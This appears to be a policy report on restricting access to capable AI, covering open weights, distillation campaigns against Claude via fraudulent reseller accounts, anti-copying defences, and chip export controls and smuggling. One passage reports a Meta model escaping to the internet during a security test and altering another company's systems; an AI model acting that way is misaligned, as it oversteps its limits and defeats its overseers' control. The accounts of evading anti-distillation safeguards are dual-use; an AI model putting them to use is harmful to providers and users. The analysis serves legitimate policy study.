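In *The Open Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves risk elsewhere. Most countries can't train a frontier model, and many lack the data centres to run one. Open weights let them use capable AI under their own control. If other governments cut off access to open weights, Gomes expects people in these countries to obtain models informally, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of how people use AI.

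His evidence includes a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. This confirms that people break such bans, as scientists and programmers did with ChatGPT in 2023. But the survey doesn't measure how many people obeyed, and a restriction might still prevent more harm than it caused even if half of all use continued in secret.

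The argument applies more strongly to a sector-based restriction that covers only closed models. An excluded firm could legally download K3.1 Pro instead of using an informal channel, and its requests would no longer appear in any provider's logs. Gomes thinks subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more people where someone can supervise them. Anthropic already does something similar, without the subsidy, by selling Fable to the public and reserving Mythos for vetted users. Gomes himself would prefer to build safeguards into the chips that run the models.

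MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants open models to go through the same government risk review as closed ones and to be banned if they fail. He points out that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would exempt it from review because the White House's framework apparently doesn't cover open models. MacCarthy is right that this makes no sense. A review matters more when a developer is about to lose control of a model, because it is the last chance to keep a dangerous one back.

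MacCarthy is less convincing about what a ban could do after a model is published. He compares it to laws against guns, pirated films and child abuse images, which governments enforce although some people break them. Films and images are the closer comparison, since they are also files. Those laws keep illegal copies off mainstream sites and away from most people, which helps a lot when harm grows with the number of users, but much less when one skilled group with one copy could attack a power grid. MacCarthy acknowledges that American law can't easily reach facilities and customers abroad, and he looks to cooperation with China to address this.

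People also disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, considers that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos's point matters more here, because a sector-based restriction is supposed to protect organisations like hospitals.

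### Whom a restriction still excludes, and for how long

Once an equivalent model is public, a sector-based restriction excludes only people who choose to obey it or have too much to lose by breaking it. According to the 2026 figures, closed models keep their lead over public ones for roughly two to seven months, and longer for hacking than for general work. That may be enough time for a software company to fix its products, but not for a rural hospital to replace its old equipment.

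Permitted users lose part of this lead while they wait for approval. A two-week wait for Anthropic's Red Team Access uses up more than a fifth of a 64-day lead. An excluded firm loses a few months of progress and then gets a comparable model without any checks.

A user only has to download an open model to get round the restriction, so the length of the lead depends heavily on whether a few companies keep publishing them. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind, while the Chinese model K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Without the Chinese releases, the lead would have been almost twice as long.

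## Copying a model through its answers

American developers and the US government say several Chinese companies trained their strong open-weight models partly on the answers of American hosted models, a technique called distillation. The stronger model's weights never leave its provider's servers, so protecting them does not prevent distillation.

### How distillation works

The developer of a weaker model collects a large number of questions, gets a stronger model to answer them, and trains the weaker model on the answers. Training adjusts the weaker model's weights to make it more likely to give the stronger model's answer to each question. With enough varied examples, it also gets better at similar questions outside its training data. The stronger model can also score the weaker model's attempts, so that the best ones guide further training. AI companies routinely use this method, called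 distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges.

The reasoning a model writes out before it answers helps a copier more than the answer alone. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests in which Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of its Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. The first solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and the second solved 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning raised the copy's failure rate by almost half, but the copy still solved most of the problems. The report gives no score for the model before this training, so the tests don't show how much ability the copying added in total.

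The copiers mostly wanted skills such as programming, step-by-step reasoning and operating other software. These probably transfer well because each example demonstrates a way of working, and a computer can often check whether the result is right. A large store of facts should be harder to copy, since each answer passes on only the facts it mentions. If so, copying is a bigger problem for a rule meant to limit hacking than for one meant to keep rare biological knowledge from spreading. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported.

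### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models the same month, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, and Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini. Lawfare reported that Anthropic later told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic (2026) added counts for other companies and newer campaigns.

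| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
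| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

At its July rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February total in about four hours, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so all of these companies were already excluded. They gained access largely through resellers that run networks of false accounts and replace each one that Anthropic closes. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. DeepSeek and Moonshot also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling them. One of those customers was working with data from a Russian defence agency.

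Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses and account data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it cites the copying as a reason to keep export controls on chips. Its February post includes no response from the three companies. China's government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

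The US government has since backed the accusations. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies and said that distillation was the core of their development strategy. Their joint advisory (2026) contains at least one mistake. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but the error makes their claim about strategy harder to rely on.

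How much companies gain from distillation is still disputed. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* called this the core question when Anthropic made its first accusations. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions, acknowledged in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company's work.

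### The April memo and what followed

On 23 April, Kratsios issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. He promised that the administration would share information with American developers, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold the copiers accountable, but the memorandum imposed no penalties. He also recognised that distillation has legitimate uses.

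The first promise led to the most action. The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments and sent Beijing a formal message. The September advisory described the copiers' tactics and recommended ways to detect them. Coordination between companies went more slowly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but Bloomberg reported in April that they shared little about distillation because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed. Just Security has called for the antitrust authorities to give the kind of assurance they gave in 2014 for sharing information about cyberattacks.

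The US government has barely begun to hold companies accountable for distillation. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which companies may not send controlled American goods without a licence. Collins (2026) reports in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the White House held off adding DeepSeek before President Trump's May meeting with Xi Jinping to avoid raising tensions. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had listed no company over distillation by mid-October. Listing might not have achieved much, since Z.ai was already on the list when it ran its distillation campaigns.

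A House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to none on 22 April. The bill would require the Commerce Department to identify the copiers and the resellers who help them, publish a list of attackers, and consider them for the Entity List. The President could also freeze their property. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), by the think tank IAPS, called this a strong framework but recommended that Congress define such copying as trade secret theft, which would open another route to sanctions. The bill apparently isn't among the three that Senator Scott agreed to attach to the annual defence bill.

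Just Security argues that leaving sanctions to the President's discretion gives him something to bargain with. Lawfare doubted from the start that the memo would frighten Chinese developers, and the evidence so far supports that view. In July, three months after the memo, DeepSeek ran the campaign with the highest daily traffic of any that Anthropic dated precisely. In November, staff of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee were still recommending that the government penalize copiers.

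### The fair-use objection

On 1 September the Justice Department supported OpenAI against the New York Times and other publishers, arguing that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use. Eight days later the security agencies published their advisory, which called it malicious for Chinese companies to train on American models' answers. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that Washington can't consistently hold both positions. The AI companies may even have a weaker copyright claim than the publishers, because American copyright protects only works with a human author, such as the Times's articles.

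The reply is that the complaint is about how the copiers got the answers. They opened accounts under false names, broke the terms of service and evaded a ban on customers in China. This argument holds against a network of fraudulent accounts but is weaker against a company that buys transcripts from someone else. Publishers also make a similar complaint about AI companies, which they say took their work without permission.

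Who owns a model's answers matters less for a sector-based restriction, because the rule exists to limit access to a dangerous ability. A copy without safeguards is dangerous regardless of ownership. A government could accept that learning from a model's answers is fair and still forbid licensed users to pass on a restricted model's answers about breaking into networks.

### What copying does to a list of permitted users

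An approved hospital could sell a large set of a restricted model's answers to a company that trains an open model on them. Everyone excluded by the rule could then download part of the restricted model's ability, and closing the hospital's account would be too late to stop them. Identity checks alone can't prevent this, because the hospital really is an approved user.

A model's answers can leak even if the hospital is honest. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' apps and routing services. MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company, apparently to collect customers' conversations. A hospital that reaches a restricted model through its software supplier may not know that the supplier keeps the answers. The rule would therefore have to bind every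 intermediary as well as every user.

Limits on volume help most when there are few accounts. Alibaba's campaign was enormous because it used so many accounts, but it averaged at most 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary office worker could send. A copier that controlled only one approved organisation in Anthropic's Red Team Access would have at most 75 users.

| Size of campaign | Daily exchanges per account, 25,000 accounts | Daily exchanges per user, 75 users |
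|---|---|---|
| 28.8 million in 45 days (Alibaba's total) | 26 | 8,533 |
| 150,000 in 45 days (DeepSeek's February total) | Fewer than one | 44 |

With 75 users, the larger campaign would be hard to miss, but the smaller one would look like a normal day's use. Nobody has published how many answers it takes to copy a particular hacking skill, so it is unclear whether 150,000 answers would be enough.

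Copying is also harder to detect in cybersecurity. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar requests focused on one narrow ability. A bank that asks a model to check every file in its systems for flaws produces much the same pattern. A low limit on volume would stop some copying, but it would also stop the bank from finishing the job it got access for.

### Would a smaller circle slow copying?

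A reseller is easier to spot on a short list of vetted customers than among many anonymous accounts. There is some evidence that restricting access this way helps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one, a distillation case, involved Fable or another model of the Mythos class. But Fable was on sale for only part of that summer, and copiers could use older models instead.

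The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Because of the June order, Fable had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3. If the agencies are right, Moonshot copied a useful amount from Fable in those few weeks, which is an argument for restricting a model from its first day.

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, yet by September an American developer judged that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete software exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's, according to the House committees' report. Z.ai may have reached that level through its own research, through copying, or both. In its letter on Alibaba, Anthropic warned that the copying campaign would help Chinese companies match the hacking ability of Mythos Preview sooner. The campaign ended four days before Fable went on sale, so it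 must have drawn mainly on weaker models that any customer could use.

By Anthropic's own account, copying the models just below the restricted one brings a rival closer to it. A rule that covers only the best model leaves its predecessors available to copy. Extending the rule to those earlier models would take away far more of the AI that businesses outside the favoured sectors already use.

### Did the defences against mass querying hold?

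Over the summer and autumn, Anthropic made its models' reasoning harder to extract, trained a classifier to recognise copying attempts, and tightened usage limits for accounts that kept trying. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that copiers now harvest about 90 to 99% less data. The company can count only the copying it notices, and it called the evidence early. Even if the estimate is right, the same cut to a campaign as large as Alibaba's would leave between 288,000 and 2.9 million exchanges, more than DeepSeek's whole February total.

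The defences are too new for anyone to know how long they will work. A key restriction covers only accounts created after 31 August, and Anthropic published its estimate six weeks later.

Copiers can also switch to another model. Z.ai tried to extract Fable's hacking ability but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. A sector-based restriction would need every provider of a comparable model to protect it from copying about equally well, but providers earn money from copiers' traffic. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill) of this traffic.

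The defences also burden permitted users. Some developers had to rewrite software that edits earlier parts of a conversation. The classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, but automated agents send many requests for one task. If each request carried a 0.1% risk and the errors were independent, an agent making 500 requests would have about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September.

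The agencies also make a riskier recommendation, that providers subtly alter answers when they suspect copying. Anthropic announced a similar method in June for people using Fable to develop competing models. It said the safeguards would be invisible to the user and would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Willison (2026). This is a clever defense against copiers, because bad training data harms them more than a refusal does. But a hospital's security team wrongly suspected of copying would get a faulty repair and have no reason to doubt it. A visible refusal is much safer for a rule that reserves capable models for hospitals and power companies, even though it also alerts copiers, who can then try another account.

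## Controls on chips and computing power

An outsider who has downloaded or copied a capable model still needs chips to run it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to hold back China's armed forces and AI companies. The controls depend on the buyer's country and corporate parent, and anyone inside the United States can buy the same chips without a licence. Even so, they are the longest-running attempt to limit who has powerful AI by controlling something other than the model.

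### How the controls work

BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered classes, including 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. A chip's class depends mainly on its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. Its H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest class starts.

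An exporter needs a licence to send these chips to China, or to a company anywhere whose ultimate parent is Chinese. For the best chips, officials apply a presumption of denial: they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. Organisations on the Entity List need a licence even for goods that others in their country can buy freely. Officials can also visit a foreign buyer before or after a sale to check that the buyer is real and the chips are still there.

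A published limit is easy to check, but a seller can design a product to stay just below it. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both calculated and exchanged data with other chips above set speeds. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. Gregory C. Allen, a think-tank researcher, told Congress in 2025 that officials had understood the problem internally by December 2022 but took until October 2023 to change the limits. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China over roughly that year, although Allen had no exact figure for the two chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole.

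### Why chips are easier to police than files

Unlike a file of model weights, a chip cannot be copied, so a smuggler who wants a thousand chips has to obtain and ship every one. Each chip also sits in one place, draws a lot of power and eventually wears out.

Regulators also have few makers of advanced chips to monitor. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that fewer than two dozen factories made these chips in 2023, and that TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated production. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that can influence these firms can restrict supply worldwide, which it cannot do with encryption software or open-weight models.

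Once chips are inside China, US officials can do little, because selling them there breaks no Chinese law.

### How many chips reached China anyway

Several groups have estimated how many restricted chips smugglers have delivered. These estimates are often in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total processing power as the mix of chips delivered.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, modelled the 2024 trade by extrapolating from known cases, with a median estimate of about 140,000 chips (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period to the end of 2025 and estimates the total in two ways.

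1. Epoch AI added up publicly alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled up for undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The median was 530,000.
2. It multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the chips each sells in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who do without a middleman. The median was 700,000.
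3. It blended the two, giving more weight to the alleged cases because indictments contain specific quantities.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports it | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

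The estimates of smuggled chips agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its second approach. The estimates depend most on the detection rate, which nobody knows. If investigators had confirmed 150,000 smuggled chips, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at a rate of 10%.

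Customs records provide a partly separate check on estimates of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with the estimated scale of smuggling, but countries' customs records also differ for ordinary reasons, such as how they record goods in transit.

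AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would be roughly 1.1 million H100s, or more H100-equivalents if many of the chips are newer and more efficient. This estimate is in the upper part of Epoch AI's range, and its date suggests that it may include most of an additional year.

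Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Smuggling grew between 2024 and 2025, partly because tighter rules made it more profitable.

### Prosecutions and inspectors

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, found four federal cases since 2025 in which prosecutors described much the same smuggling route, through shell companies with false paperwork. The sums in these cases vary widely.

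| Case | Charges made public | What prosecutors alleged |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | 400 older A100 chips exported, with about $3.9 million in payments from China |
| Hao Global, Texas | December 2025 | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported |
| Employees of the server maker Supermicro, New York | March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company, $510 million of them sent to China in a few weeks of 2025 |

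The owner of Hao Global pleaded guilty, but the Supermicro case is ongoing. On 8 December, prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Sam Shao, to the case. They allege that he worked on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). They also allege that he used his own companies to hide who was ordering the servers, and that the group showed US inspectors replica servers after the real ones had gone to China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports the Justice Department's claim that one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. One of his co-defendants, Yih-Shyan Wally Liaw, is awaiting trial, and no court has yet tested these allegations.

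The new charges also suggest that Epoch AI may have counted some servers twice in its list of alleged cases. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list, and Epoch AI counted them separately because they seemed to involve different companies. An overlap would lower its estimate but not invalidate it, because Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

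BIS is small for this job. In the mid-2020s it had fewer than 600 employees and an annual budget of around $190 million. The sales alleged in the Supermicro case were worth about 13 times that. In fiscal year 2023 it made about 1,500 end-use checks abroad, but these covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. One officer was responsible for both Southeast Asia and Australia. If the allegation about replicas is true, inspectors can also complete a check without detecting a violation.

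A sector-based restriction inside one country would be easier to enforce than export controls in some ways, since inspectors would not need a foreign government's permission to visit, but they would have far more places to inspect. Smuggling cases worth prosecuting involve hundreds or thousands of chips, while a firm could run one forbidden model on very few.

### The present rules on sales to China

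Washington has changed the rules often, and not always in the same direction.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First general control on advanced AI chips |
| October 2023 | Limits redrawn to cover the A800 and H800 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing to most of the world |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits |
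| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will drop the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, after which China restricted imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the H200 |
| November 2026 | Licence required for large-scale remote use by Chinese companies |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider sales to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. Nvidia's H200, which is an H100 with more memory, qualifies. The presumption of denial still applies to Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. China may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers have received. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of each batch, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses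 the chips remotely.

EconoTimes (2026) reports that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, which US government records mark "Approved, not shipped". China's government has been one obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August it let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s, but most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in one quarter, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries its interim chief executive's account.

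The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will give Chinese-headquartered companies "significant" computing power. Before then, a Chinese company could still rent restricted chips in another country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several buildings. Operators must also find out who owns their customers, and operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

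The same rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporters file reports.

One exemption looks a little like a sector preference. The remote-access control doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because BIS doesn't consider them a comparable threat. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, so a data centre that relies on it has to know what its customer is running. The customer has a strong incentive to describe its work as recommendations.

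### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration went further in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, set up licensing for nearly the whole world. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, could get none. Most other countries faced a cap on chips, which companies could raise by meeting security standards or governments by making an agreement with Washington.

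It also contained the first US export control on model weights, which covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody could send these weights to the embargoed countries. In other countries outside the allied group, only companies headquartered in an allied country could store them, and only in data centres that met strict rules on cybersecurity, buildings and staff.

Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open one. This makes sense, since restricting a model does little good when an equally good one is free to download. But it also meant that any company, including a Chinese one, could have ended the controls on a closed American model by publishing a better open one.

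Chip makers, several foreign governments and some members of Congress disliked the rule. Seven Republican senators wrote in April 2025 that it would push buyers towards cheap Chinese substitutes. In May BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would not enforce the rule. It stayed on the books, unenforced, for 18 months until the November 2026 rule formally repealed it and removed the category for weights. There is no evidence on whether the control on weights would have worked.

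### What the controls did to each side

The controls have kept China short of computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the United States. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more power for the same work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including smuggled chips and rented foreign ones, compared with about 20 million worldwide.

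The shortage has not stopped Chinese companies from serving capable models. In December DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. A supplier that can't match Nvidia at building giant clusters can still make chips good enough to run models for users.

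The costs to American and allied firms are harder to add up. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia has taken Chinese data centres out of its sales forecast. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled in about two weeks after the November rule. Some of that business may return once operators have their licences. Chinese customers who switched to domestic chips will be harder to win back, and their purchases help fund Huawei's next design.

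### Running a trillion-parameter model

Chip controls limit how many chips people can get, so their usefulness for enforcing a sector-based restriction depends on how many chips a forbidden user needs. For example, a model with one trillion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights), each stored in 4 bits, needs about 500 gigabytes of memory to hold its weights.

1. One trillion numbers at 4 bits each is 4 trillion bits.
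2. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights take up 500 billion bytes, or 500 GB.
3. An H100 has 80 GB of memory. Dividing 500 by 80 gives 6.25, so the weights fit on seven chips.

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Seven chips leave 60 GB for that, and the usual eight-chip server leaves 140 GB. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so they need 20 such chips, or three of these servers. A user willing to wait longer for each answer could run the smaller model from the ordinary memory of a large server, which no AI chip rule covers.

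Training is a different matter. At full speed, eight chips would need around 40 years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations.

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one. A Chinese company that rents 760 H100s abroad stays just under the November threshold. At full speed, those chips would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations, and real clusters run well below full speed. The same chips could hold 95 copies of the trillion-parameter model, one on each eight-chip server, and every copy could serve many people at once. BIS aimed the rule at training, and the threshold is reasonable for that purpose. A rule meant to keep outsiders from using a model would have to cover even a single server.

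Leaks also matter more under a sector-based rule than under export controls on China. Export controls still limit the size of China's largest training runs even if a tenth of its chips are smuggled in. But an excluded firm needs only one server to run a model, so every firm that gets one can use the model despite the rule.

### Checking cloud customers

Most firms would rent their chips, so a government could make cloud companies ask customers what sector they belong to. Ansari rates the tools for this on a scale from usable today to speculative. Providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and they can close accounts. Ansari rates identity checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no new science. Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, called for such checks on foreign customers.

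Software can also guess what a customer is doing from power use and network traffic. Classifiers using this data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but the customers in those tests were not trying to hide, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who are. Recognising training wouldn't help much, because an excluded firm wants to run a finished model, and cloud companies usually can't identify which model a customer is running.

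A refused customer can go to another provider or split an order among several. Splitting an order disrupts a large training run, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly, although Ansari notes that developers have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Splitting does not hinder someone who only runs a model, because each copy works independently.

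A check at the level of one server would also burden film studios, drug researchers and university laboratories, which rent eight-chip servers for work unrelated to capable language models. The rule would make all of them prove their sector to find the few customers running something forbidden.

### Chips that report their location

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip is near. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least about 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A chip in a Singapore data centre could answer much faster. The method would also expose a replica server, which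 has no key to sign with.

Ansari considers the software version near-term and cites an estimate that a few dozen timing servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already has suitable security features. A version that resists someone who takes the chip apart needs more research.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't comment.

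The act, which Senator Scott apparently agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, would require exported chips to have some security mechanism within a year of the act becoming law. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections instead of location signals. Unless inspections are random or at very short notice, the owner can move the chips before the inspector arrives. That objection looks stronger after the charges about replica servers than it did in November.

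For a sector-based restriction, location says almost nothing. A hospital and an online casino may rent chips in the same building.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Engineers have also designed chips that stop working or slow down without permission. Each chip would hold an allowance of computation that shrinks with use, and it would accept more only if a regulator had signed the renewal. In one proposal, a chip whose allowance has run out drops to 1% of its normal speed. The added circuits are small. One design spreads 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors, for a total of up to about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

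*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious version, in which a second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a sealed case that erases its secret keys if anyone opens it. The processor could require a valid licence only for certain work, such as computations above a set size. It could also keep a model's weights encrypted so that only approved devices can unlock them.

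That last feature comes closer to a sector-based restriction than anything else in chip design. A developer could put a capable model on a hospital's own machines, where the hospital could use it but not copy the file. This would remove the risk of a leak, which is the main weakness of verified downloads. It would not restrict models whose weights are already public, and someone would still have to decide which buyers count as hospitals.

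Nobody has built an AI chip that needs a licence to keep running. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature, so a government that started now could not rely on it until the early 2030s. Chips already sold would keep running without a licence. Foreign buyers would also have good reason to refuse chips that the US government can switch off, and could buy from Huawei instead.

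| Mechanism | Readiness, by Ansari's ratings | What a sector-based restriction would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Closing cloud accounts | Usable now | A way to know which accounts to close |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Knowledge of which model the customer runs |
| Location by timed signals | Near-term in software | Any link between place and sector |
| Renewable licences | Needs research | Control over chips already in use |

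### Whom the chip controls excluded, for how long, and at what cost

For four years, chip controls have kept Chinese companies from legally buying the best chips in the quantities they want. ChinaTalk estimates that those companies still have about a seventh of the world's AI computing power, some of it from smuggled chips. The controls have so far limited how large a cluster China can build, though smuggled chips may make up a third of the supply. How long that limit lasts depends mostly on how quickly Huawei can raise production.

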